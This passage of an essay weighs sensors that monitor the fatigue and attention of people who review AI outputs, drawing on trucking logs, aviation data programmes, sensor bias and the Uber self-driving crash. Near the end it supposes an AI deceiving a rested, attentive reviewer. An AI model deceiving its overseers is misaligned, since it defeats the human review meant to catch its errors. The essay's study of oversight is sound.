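Since December 2017, the United States has required most long-distance trucks to log driving hours electronically, to reduce driver fatigue. Scott, Balthrop and Miller found that drivers then broke the hours limits less often, but crashes did not fall. Drivers at small firms committed more unsafe driving violations, such as speeding, probably to make up lost time. The sociologist Karen Levy argues in her book *Data Driven* that such technology does not address the economic causes of fatigue, including pay by the mile and unpaid waiting. Similarly, a camera that detects overload would do little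 for an overseer whose employer gives her too many outputs to review.

People also learn to fool sensors. Some Tesla drivers attached weights to the steering wheel so the car would respond as if a hand were on it, and in 2018 the US road-safety agency ordered one manufacturer to stop selling such a device. An overseer could fool an eye tracker more easily, by looking at each clause for long enough without reading it.

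Airlines have gained pilots' cooperation with some monitoring by limiting how they use the data. Many analyse flight recordings for risky patterns, under agreements that protect individual pilots. The US Federal Aviation Administration promises not to use data from approved programmes to punish pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Yet the largest US pilots' union has long opposed video cameras in the cockpit, partly because it fears misuse. Pilots may therefore be more willing to have the aircraft recorded than to be recorded themselves.

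Feedback to managers may have helped to reduce fatigue in the Australian truck fleet, so keeping data from managers could lose that benefit. But a manager can use fatigue data either to change the rota or to discipline the driver, so drivers have good reason to care how it is used.

### When sensors work less well for some people

Discipline based on these readings would be unfair even if managers treated everyone alike, because the readings are less accurate for some people than for others. Glasses can interfere with eye tracking, and thick or tightly curled hair can keep EEG electrodes from touching the scalp. In 2022, a Chinese car blogger complained that the driver monitor in his Xpeng car mistook his small eyes for sleepiness and lowered his driving score. PERCLOS can also miss real sleepiness, as it did with the older drivers who had gone a night without sleep.

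The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Bent and colleagues tested six wearable devices on 53 people in 2020 and found no significant difference in accuracy between skin tones, even though darker skin absorbs more of the light that optical heart monitors use. Errors were about 30% higher during activity than at rest. Software that infers emotions from faces has shown more bias. In 2018, Lauren Rhue tested two commercial programs on photographs of professional basketball players, and one rated Black players as angrier than white players who were smiling just as much.

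A modest difference in false alarm rates can make a large difference in who is disciplined. Suppose an employer takes one fatigue reading a day for 20 days and reprimands anyone with three or more alarms. Two reviewers are never tired, but the camera wrongly flags the first in 10% of readings and the second, whose eyes it measures less well, in 20%. If the errors are independent, the first has a 32% chance of a reprimand and the second a 79% chance.

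To find such differences, an employer may need to know the ethnicity or disabilities of the people in the test, which the GDPR normally makes difficult. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, set out in the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), let more companies process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, including companies that use AI systems made by others. The permission does not require anyone to test for bias, and any processing must be strictly necessary. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

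### Protection or surveillance?

One argument for monitoring is that it could protect overseers from unfair blame by their organisations. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A fatigue record could show that a reviewer was too tired to catch an error, and that her employer knew this but kept sending her work.

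A recording can both help and harm the person it shows. In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down at her phone. Footage from a camera inside the car became evidence against her, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. But US accident investigators also criticised Uber for failing to address its drivers' complacency. Before the crash, the company rarely reviewed such footage, though it could have done so to check whether drivers were watching the road.

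The objection to monitoring is that employers would control the sensors, the thresholds and the records, so they could punish an overseer for a poor reading and ignore one that showed she needed a break. Good readings could harm her too. Suppose an AI deceives a reviewer who is rested, calm and looking at the right page. Her readings would all be normal, and her employer could conclude that she was fit to judge and had been careless, even though normal readings are no evidence that she could have caught the lie.

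A defender of monitoring could reply that employers already judge overseers on less evidence, and that rules can prevent much of this abuse. The reviewer could see her own readings and keep a copy for her defence, while managers saw only group totals for planning shifts. She could also have a right to stop work after a fatigue alarm without losing pay. Such rules would make a drowsiness camera much easier to accept, particularly for night work. A suspicion sensor would still be hard to justify, because it would record what an overseer privately thinks of the system her employer wants her to approve, and because there is much weaker evidence that it works.
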